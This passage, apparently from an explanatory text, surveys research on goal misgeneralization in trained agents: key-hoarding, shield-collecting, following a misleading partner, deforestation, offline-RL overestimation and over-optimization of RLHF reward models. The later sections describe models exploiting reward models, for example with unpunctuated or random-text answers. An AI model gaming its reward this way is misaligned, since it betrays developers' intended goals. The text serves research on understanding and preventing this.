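The effect of straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is surprising, because a mouse can't walk through walls and an efficient one would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suspect that cheese close to the fork in a straight line attracts the mouse even when the path is long, although they are less sure of this than of the effect of steps. (They also found signals inside the network that track the position of the cheese.) A mouse may therefore take the path to the cheese in one maze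 and the path to the corner in another, even if the cheese is the same number of steps away and the same distance from the corner in both.

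## Agents that go on valuing things after their use has ended

The corner of the maze merely marked where the mouse's cheese had been in training. Other things do help an agent earn reward, but only under certain conditions. A key is useful while there is something left to unlock, and a shield is useful while something might attack. If those conditions hold throughout training, the agent does not need to learn them. The rule "collect keys" then earns as much reward as "collect keys while there are still chests to open", and the two rules lead to different behavior only later, when the chests run out.

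An agent that follows the shorter rule treats a means as an end. The designer wanted it to seek useful keys, but it seeks all keys, so it over-extends the category. Unlike in the yellow gem case, the objects need not be new to the agent. The keys look the same as they did in training, and only their usefulness has changed.

### Spare keys

Langosco and colleagues built a game called Keys and Chests around this idea, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest gives a reward. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes twice as many keys as chests.

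With K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests, the smaller of the two numbers. Take mazes with three of one object and six of the other:

| | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open | Gain from one more key | Gain from one more chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Test | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In training, every key is worth a chest and the chests can't run out. In the test, half the keys are worthless.

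The trained agent nevertheless went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. In training it would normally have used its keys soon after finding them, so a long row of them in the corner was probably unfamiliar too.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Chests remained part of the goal because an agent that never opened one would have received no reward in training.

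How much return the agent loses depends on the form of the error. At Langosco and colleagues' usual discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour to fetch spare keys reduces a chest's discounted value by about 10%. An agent that spends the whole episode chasing the keys in its inventory never opens the remaining chests. The average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but the two figures are directly comparable only if the agent could open the same number of chests in both.

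Training did contain some evidence that keys were not valuable in themselves, since picking one up never gave a reward. But this evidence could not correct the agent, because picking up the key was the right move anyway. Correcting it would have required mazes with spare keys, and only some of those would have helped. An agent that collects spare keys after opening the last chest loses no reward, and one that collects them earlier only delays its reward, which reduces its discounted return slightly. A short time limit would have increased this loss.

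### Shields without monsters

Monster Gridworld, the apple-collecting game of Shah and colleagues, also contains shields. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. When a monster catches an agent that holds a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points. The agent can carry up to ten shields, but five are enough to destroy all the monsters, after which it should concentrate on apples.

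Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length. They discarded the best and worst seed in each group and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had very little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples.

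The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, as one would expect if they were only walking over the shields by chance. Both groups had seen the monster-free grid in training and had learned that shields no longer mattered there.

Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from preferring shields only while there are monsters to preferring them always, and place the agents trained on 25 steps in the middle, possibly because these agents had seen the number of monsters fall during training. If shields attracted them less with two monsters left than with five, the attraction might weaken further with none, without disappearing. But perhaps no single agent was in the middle. The published curves are averages over eight agents, and a mixture of agents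 that ignored shields and agents that always preferred them could produce the same average.

As with the keys, the agents had received points for apples and never for shields. A person told this could work out that shields were only protection, but training just strengthens the actions that preceded a high return. In a grid full of monsters, picking up a shield is one of those actions.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an essay based on a discussion at a summer school, lists several rules that would do about equally well in the short episodes: collecting shields and apples, collecting shields only while monsters exist, or collecting exactly five shields and then turning to apples. The essay suggests that training tends to find the simplest such rule, because a simple rule fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network carry it out. With three parameters,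 for example, fixing one leaves a plane of possible settings and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to reach the plane.

This is a guess, as the essay acknowledges, and it fits the results only loosely. The first rule is the simplest of the three, but agents that followed it exactly would not have cut back on shields when the monsters disappeared. A commenter on the essay proposes that the order in which an agent learns things matters more than how simple they are.

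The agent in Monster Gridworld destroys the monsters, and so itself ends the conditions it trained under. The agent in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld does much the same by cutting down the trees it depends on.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues also report an unplanned case, in an agent from Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. That team wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching another player.

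The agent moves over rough ground among coloured spheres, which it has to visit in a cyclic order that changes at random between episodes. It gains a point for the first sphere it visits and for each correct one after that, and loses a point for each wrong one. Because the cycle works in both directions, a random guess at the order of n spheres is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. In training, a scripted partner that knew the order was present part of the time. The agent received no reward for following the partner, although a separate training signal taught its network to track the partner's position.

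The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had left. In 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed went in the direction the partner had shown. The agent could also follow the recorded movements of a human player, although it had trained only with scripted partners.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed this partner too, and did far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows a correct partner through 21 spheres earns 21 points, while one that follows the anti-expert gains one point for the first sphere and loses 20 for the rest, for a total of −19. In the original team's tests, the agent kept to a wrong route shown by its partner even after the partner was gone.

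The agent's inputs include its most recent reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem, but training had given it no reason to use the reward for that. Its partners during training were nearly perfect, so a lost point would usually have meant that the agent had strayed from the partner's route and needed to follow more closely.

The training procedure also kept the partner useful on purpose. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent depended on it by

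CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the partner's own score and the three A's are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores ½ + ¼ = 0.75. One that also remembers scores 1, and one that gains nothing from the partner scores 0.

On flat ground with four spheres and no obstacles, the measure rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept increasing. The agent had learned to find the order by trying spheres out. To prevent this in their main agent, the researchers made its tasks harder whenever the measure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. This kept the main agent at the stage where following a partner worked best. Longer training on easy tasks might not have solved the problem, because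 an agent that can find the order alone may still follow a bad partner when it has one.

The agent learned a category something like "partners worth following", which included every partner it met. The researchers partly wanted this breadth. The human player was as new to the agent as the anti-expert, so an agent that followed only familiar partners would have rejected both. The two differ in whether their routes earn points. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims, so that the agent learns to choose whom to copy.

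Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration. Its behaviour is also consistent with still seeking points but assuming that its partner knows the order. The same difficulty arises with the medical AI of Bellot and colleagues, whose wrong prescriptions could come from a mistaken belief. The long run of penalties counts somewhat against the idea that Shah and colleagues' agent is mistaken about its partner, but an agent that never learned to treat penalties as evidence about its partner would behave the same way.

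### Why the means can be easier to learn than the end

Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent learned to seek keys partly because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests. The agent must find a key for each chest before opening it, and early in training, when it still moves almost at random, it often picks up a key without reaching a chest.

The critic makes this effect stronger. Suppose that an agent without a key finds one half the time, and that an agent with a key goes on to open a chest 95% of the time because chests are everywhere. If a chest is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, an accurate critic gives these estimates of the reward:

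- before the agent finds a key: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- once it holds a key: 0.95
- once it has opened the chest: 1

Finding the key raises the expected reward by 0.475, while opening the chest adds only 0.05. Training strengthens actions according to how far the outcome exceeds the critic's estimate, so about 90% of the reinforcement goes to the moves that led to the key. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance follows from the surplus of chests. If chests were scarce and keys plentiful, most of the reinforcement would go to finding the chest.

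The sphere-visiting task provides more direct evidence that an intermediate cue can matter. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), a later version of the work, describes an agent trained without a partner. It scored nothing and learned to avoid the spheres, since visiting them in the wrong order costs points. Agents with a partner to follow learned the task, and in the simple world they eventually outdid the partner. With this training method, the agents therefore needed to follow a partner to get anywhere near the intended goal.

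In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked when an agent does better if it is rewarded for the means as well as the end. They separated fitness, the measure they used to judge an agent, from the reward it learned from, and searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lived on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes and gained a unit of fitness whenever it ate. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food in the next step, before the food escaped. They tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the largest reward for eating and a smaller one for opening a box.

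This remained true, in a weaker form, when there was no food for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The best reward function then penalised hunger less while a box was opening (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The animal spent the first half of its life opening boxes without getting any food, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Opening boxes was still useful then, but some other reward functions made animals open boxes even more often, and those animals did not take the time to eat.

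The second experiment produced a much larger difference. A bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it, and each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. These are the average numbers of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

| What the bird was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
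| Eating, and doing what it had not done recently in that place | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating. The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because it planned with a faulty model of its world and kept expecting worms where it had found them before. Rewarding novelty made up for this fault. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that a creature that fully understood the world would do best to value only its number of descendants. Valuing the steps that lead to descendants helps creatures whose understanding is incomplete.

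These experiments show that rewarding a means can help a limited learner, but not that an agent rewarded only for the end will learn on its own to value the means, because the researchers' search added the reward for the means. Keys and Chests is evidence that an agent can learn this on its own, but it is a single game designed to produce that result.

### The comparison with evolution

Keys and Chests fits the analogy with human evolution that Langosco and colleagues draw, which they trace in discussions of AI back to at least 2016. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful afterwards, just as calories were scarce for most of human history and are now plentiful for many people. Those people still like rich food well beyond the point where it helps them survive or have children.

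Whether this tells us much about trained agents is debatable, partly because it is unclear which of the two processes in Singh and colleagues' account corresponds to training. Evolution determines what an animal finds rewarding from birth (primary reward), and the animal then learns during its life how to get it. Things that predict a primary reward become rewarding too, but this secondary reward fades unless the primary one keeps following it. Curiosity does not fade in this way, and children explore very soon after birth, so Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built it in.

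A key in the maze looks more like a secondary reward, because the designers set the reward for chests and the agent learned during training that keys lead to it. If so, the agent's interest in keys should fade once spare keys stop leading to chests, provided that it is still learning. But Langosco and colleagues tested the agent after training had ended, when it was no longer learning. A person who eats too much sugar keeps learning, but the taste for sugar persists because it is inborn. The unwanted behaviour may therefore persist for different reasons in the two cases.

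A defender of the comparison can answer that the whole of training corresponds to evolution, and the finished network to an animal with inborn tastes. This answer works best for agents that keep adapting after training, such as the one that followed its partner. Its network was fixed, but it could still learn a new route within an episode. It could not unlearn the reliance on partners that training had built in.

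Evolution also has no intentions, so the human taste for sugar is not an error in the sense that applies to trained agents. The human case also doesn't show how often agents go on valuing things that are no longer useful, or how hard this is to prevent. People's ancestors could not have adapted to supermarkets in advance, whereas Shah and colleagues got rid of the surplus shield-collecting by training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25.

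## How an agent's own choices take it beyond its training data

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect what input it gets next. As the agent's skill grows, it can therefore bring about situations that were missing from its training. An agent also takes the action it rates highest, so it is likely to choose any actions it has rated far too high.

### Clearing the forest

In Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees. It gets a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow at random on empty squares. The game has no episodes and no separate test. The agent learns throughout one unbroken run, so its training data at any moment are everything that has happened so far. (For speed, the researchers ran 256 copies of the grid at once with a shared policy.)

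When n trees are standing, and n is less than ten, the chance that a new tree appears in a given step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11,

but never less than one in a million. This gives the following rates of regrowth:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24.3% | 4 steps |
| 3 | 17.3% | 6 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 12 steps |
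| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent that keeps the grid nearly full can harvest a tree every three or four steps indefinitely. Losing a few trees does little harm, but losing the last one is disastrous.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely felled a tree, so it nearly always had about ten around it. Any improvement in its chopping earned more points. At this stage, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible required the same behavior, because the agent was too clumsy to cause a shortage. Once it became skilled enough to cause one, it cleared most of the 256 grids of trees and earned almost nothing for a long time.

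Shah and colleagues also tested the policy at several points in the run, on grids with a fixed number of trees. Around the time of the collapse, the agent still went to chop trees when only one to three were left. Later it left those last few alone, and the forest recovered. By the end of the run, it ignored trees when six or fewer were standing, chopped readily when there were seven or more, and usually kept between six and nine trees standing.

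The reward was the same throughout, so the agent could learn restraint from it, but it first had to experience scarcity, which happened only when it caused it. When the researchers lowered the minimum chance of regrowth from one in a million to zero, the agent still cleared the forest, and the trees never grew back.

### Why the best-looking action looks too good

Unlike the agent that cleared the forest, an agent that learns from a fixed set of records gets no new data. Engineers use this method, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous and they already have records of what some other controller did.

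Many of these agents have a critic that rates each action separately. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and a′ is the action the agent would now choose in s′. The records contain r and s′ but may not contain a′. In that case the critic has to guess the value of an action that nobody took, and its guess becomes part of the target for an action that somebody did take.

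Suppose ten actions are missing from the records, all of them are worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, that estimate will be about 1.54 on average. The average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100, so the agent overrates its choice more when it has more options to compare.

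The overestimate can also build up. The 1.54 is multiplied by γ and added to the target for the previous action, and the same may happen one step earlier. If γ is 0.99 and every step adds new errors of the same size, the estimates would climb towards 1.54 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 152, even though no action earns any reward.

Nguyen and colleagues had to search for pictures that fooled a classifier. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action does the same kind of search every time it chooses an action.

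*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same records. One agent controlled the robot and produced the records, while the other only learned from them. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from records of a million steps by an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

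The agent that controls the robot also makes errors, but when it overrates an action, it tries that action and the disappointing result goes into the records. Fujimoto and colleagues note that optimism can even help this agent by encouraging exploration. The agent that only learns from the records can't test the actions it overrates, so it doesn't discover its errors. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar trouble in Atari games, where the existing algorithms did worse than the agent that had produced the data. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

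### Marking down what the data do not support

Fujimoto and colleagues address this by keeping the agent close to its records. An additional network learns which actions are typical in each situation and proposes some of them. The agent then chooses among small variations on these. They prove that in worlds without randomness, an agent can calculate a policy's value without error, whatever the reward, only if the policy keeps to actions and situations in the records.

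Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the ratings instead. Along with its usual task, their critic has to keep the following quantity small:

α × (average Q of the actions the agent favours − average Q of the recorded actions).

Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's ratings of actions the agent favours and raises its ratings of recorded actions. If the agent favours the recorded actions, the two effects cancel out, but an untried action only has its rating lowered. With a large enough penalty weight α, the critic's estimate of the overall policy's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. Kumar and colleagues prove this for simple critics and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

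They also compared estimated and true values for Hopper. The table shows the estimate minus the true value for their method, for a simpler version that lowers ratings without raising those of recorded actions, and for a common precaution that trains 20 critics and uses the lowest estimate:

| Source of the records | Conservative Q-learning | Simpler version | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
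| A mediocre agent | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |
| A mixture of agents | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| A mediocre agent and an expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |

Using twenty critics did not prevent overestimation, presumably because they learned from the same records and overrated many of the same actions. Every conservative estimate was too low, which is much less harmful but still has a drawback.

To see the cost, add a recorded action worth 0.5 to the ten untried ones. Without a penalty, the agent will prefer one of the untried actions about 39 times out of 40 and get nothing. If the critic deducts 2 from each untried action, this happens only about 6% of the time. But if one of the ten is really worth 2, the deduction makes it look worthless on average, and the agent will usually pass it over. The agent used to over-extend the category of actions worth taking, and now it under-extends it. (An agent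 that can ask for help in unfamiliar situations has another option.)

This trade should help most when data are scarce, and the results fit that, though they cover only five Atari games. With 1% of another agent's experience to learn from, conservative Q-learning beat both rival methods in all five games. With 10%, it came first in three and fell behind in the other two.

### Reward models as classifiers of good answers

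Language models can go beyond their data in a similar way. People can't judge every answer a language model produces in training, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model is in effect a classifier of good answers. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, as in a classifier with two labels. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

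The comparisons come from answers the language model gave before this training, and the training changes its answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimization itself therefore changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Measuring the effect with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the gold standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Finally, they selected answers or trained a model for high proxy scores and measured how the gold score changed.

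Their simplest method was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as the agent picks the best-looking of ten actions. They measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

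- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would give these gold scores:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

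Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it also predicted the results for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher even when they are far too long. Random error alone would not cause this fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so choosing from more answers still helps.

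The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the proxy misjudges the answers that optimization leads to. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) theoretically analyzes reward models that rank either the best or the worst answers in reverse order, and concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. A reward model could therefore do well on a test of typical answers and still be a poor target for training.

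In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The penalty acted like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons.

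### Attempts to keep reward models reliable

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes over-optimization as a consistent pattern across training methods and model sizes. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly where reward models fail and how much the remedies help.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how a proxy reward model fails outside its training data. They call an answer unsupported if it contains a word, or piece of a word, that would not occur at that point in that data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as reinforcement learning went on.

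Dai and colleagues' remedy resembles conservative Q-learning. It gives unsupported words the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported ones alone. In simulations with proxy reward models of three sizes, the gold score kept rising, while most of the alternatives still suffered from over-optimization. One alternative combined four reward models, but all four can score the same strange answer too highly. Another penalised distance from the original language model, but an answer can be close to that model and still be unlike the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues' method assumes that the reward model scores answers similar to its training data correctly, and it can't help if those scores are wrong.

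Another approach is to look for the bad answers in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 such answers to the training comparisons as examples of bad answers. RLHF could then run for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit the reward model. After two rounds of this adversarial training, their attack no longer worked, but a different attack might still work.

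Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models is a useful warning. For ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05), so penalising it there would mostly add noise. For answers designed to fool a reward model, the correlation was −0.70. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that language models trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a language model acting as judge preferred their answers.

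Developers can also correct the reward model by collecting new comparisons as the answers change, just as an agent corrects its critic by trying an action. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69βd, but the fourth only 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the language model from its original state each round. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so it doesn't strictly apply to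 runs that restart this way. Language models that continued from an over-optimized state often failed to recover, even when they were later trained with a better reward model.

Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters this way and had a stronger judge grade them every 20 steps on questions from a separate test. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The fall can't be explained by the stronger judge being too strict, since that would have lowered its scores throughout. Yang and colleagues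 can't rule out that the stronger judge made different errors as the answers changed, but they found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like.

The proposed remedy removes a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, scores on science questions fell 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without the remedy, and both were higher than the scores late in training under either condition. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than removing criteria. But the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak has passed, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much to run.

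## How earlier training affects what an agent pursues later

Earlier training continues to affect agents in mazes, as it does Wolf and colleagues' over-optimized language models. Brown and Young trained agents on one coloured shape and then on another. They tested whether the agents would drop the old goal, or behave erratically when they met objects from neither stage, as a designer might expect.

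### Training in two stages

The mazes are 8 by 8 squares. Each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, and the program discards any maze with open squares the agent can't reach. In each stage, an agent trains for 3 million steps to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) give 12 possible goals.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these goals, then copied every agent eight times and trained each copy on a different red or black goal, producing 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue as a second goal because red and blue each occupy a single channel of the agent's picture, so blue should give much the same results as red. They trained another 190 agents to study distractors, for a total of 298. The 24 test objects included one colour (green) and two shapes (the circle and the hollow diamond)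 that had never been goals.

### A single ranking

Nothing in this training forces an agent to be consistent. It could prefer a green ring to a red plus, a red plus to a black circle, and a black circle to a green ring. To check for this, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The chance that the agent picks object A over object B is then

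1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

where V_A and V_B are the scores, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's 276 pairs and used them to predict its favourite in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, leaving out near-ties, where guessing would give 50%.

Each agent's choices therefore roughly follow one ranking of the 24 objects, most of which it was never trained to reach. Even a network that responds strongly to red and weakly to everything else would produce a consistent ranking. Reaching neither object also has a score, and most objects scored below it, so the agents did not pursue everything.

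### What the first goal leaves behind

To see which features mattered, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. Shape usually outweighed colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest of the features used in training, perhaps because the walls are also black, which makes the colour a poor guide to where the goal is. The preference for shape varied between agents. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

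Preferences from the first stage of training persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared those whose first goal had a certain feature with those whose training differed only in that feature. The first group valued the feature much more. Agents that trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects, so retraining tended to widen the category instead of replacing it.

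When the two goals shared a feature, the order of training mattered. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. This resembles the gradient starvation seen in classifiers. The cross in particular often ended up with a much lower value if it came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

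Brown and Young mention a related effect, in which neural networks lose some of their general ability to learn as training goes on. This can't be the whole explanation, because a general loss would weaken every new feature in the second stage, but new features did much better when the first goal had shared nothing with the second.

The learning curves also show this overlap. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed and then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals, the reward did not drop at all, because the category the agent learned in the first stage already included the new object.

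### A model with ten weights

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in the agent's network with ten weights, one for each colour and each shape. The weights are called latent because nobody observes them directly.

An object is a list φ of ten numbers, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. Its value to the agent is

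v = φ · Sw,

where w stands for the ten weights and S is a 10-by-10 table called the saliency matrix. If S is the identity matrix, which leaves the weights as they are, the value of a red cross is just the weight of red plus the weight of cross. Other choices of S let some features gain value faster than others, or let training on one feature change the value of another. When the maze contains a single object, the agent reaches it with probability

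p = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The model treats training as a climb towards higher values of

J = p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The quantity h is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half. Without this term, the goal's value would keep growing for as long as training continued. The slope of h is −v, so the steepest way up is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

All the movement is in the direction Sᵀφ, and it stops when v reaches 1/τ, the target value. If a stage starts from weights w₀ and runs until it stops, it ends at

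w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in Sᵀφ. The bracket contains the shortfall, meaning the target minus the value the goal already has.

The ten weights are a point in ten-dimensional space, and the points that give the goal exactly its target value form a flat surface, a hyperplane. Training moves the weights to the nearest point on that surface. The next stage starts there and moves them to the nearest point on the surface for the new goal. Old preferences survive in the model because this changes the weights no more than the new goal requires.

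### A red cross, then a black cross

If S is the identity matrix, all the weights start at 0 and the target value is 2 (so τ is 0.5), training on a red cross has to raise its value from 0 to 2. Red and cross share the increase equally, so each ends up with a weight of 1.

The second goal is a black cross. It already has a value of 1, because the agent values crosses, so the shortfall is only 1. Black and cross share this, which gives cross 1.5 and black 0.5. Red keeps its weight of 1, since nothing in the second stage involves it. Other training histories give other weights:

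| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Now offer the agent from the third row a red ring and a black ring. It has never trained on rings, so their values are 1 and 0.5. With two objects a and b in the maze, the model's probability of reaching a is

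e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The agent should reach the red ring in 51% of episodes, the black ring in 31% and neither in the rest. Its latest goal was black, yet it favours red. An agent trained only on the black cross should do the opposite, reaching the black ring 58% of the time and the red one 21%.

Under the same arithmetic, order has no effect if the two goals share no features. Training on a red cross and then a black ring leaves all four features with a weight of 1, as does the reverse order. Both results match what Brown and Young observed.

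A distractor also changes the weights, because the model has to make the goal more likely than the distractor. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring and all weights start at 0. In the first training step, the weight for cross increases twice as much as the weight for red, while the weight for ring decreases as much as the weight for red increases. Red still helps the agent a little, since going to a red object is better than going nowhere, but it no longer distinguishes the goal from everything else in the maze.

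### Which features look alike to the network

In practice Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' behaviour. The product SSᵀ measures how similar two features are as far as the agent is concerned, because training on a goal φ from zero weights gives any other object φ′ the value

(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

The diagonal of this table gives the strength of each feature. Cross comes out at 8.9, ring and plus at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6. From these and the other entries one can work out how the gain in a goal's value divides between its colour and its shape:

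| Training goal | Share of the gain going to colour | Share going to shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |

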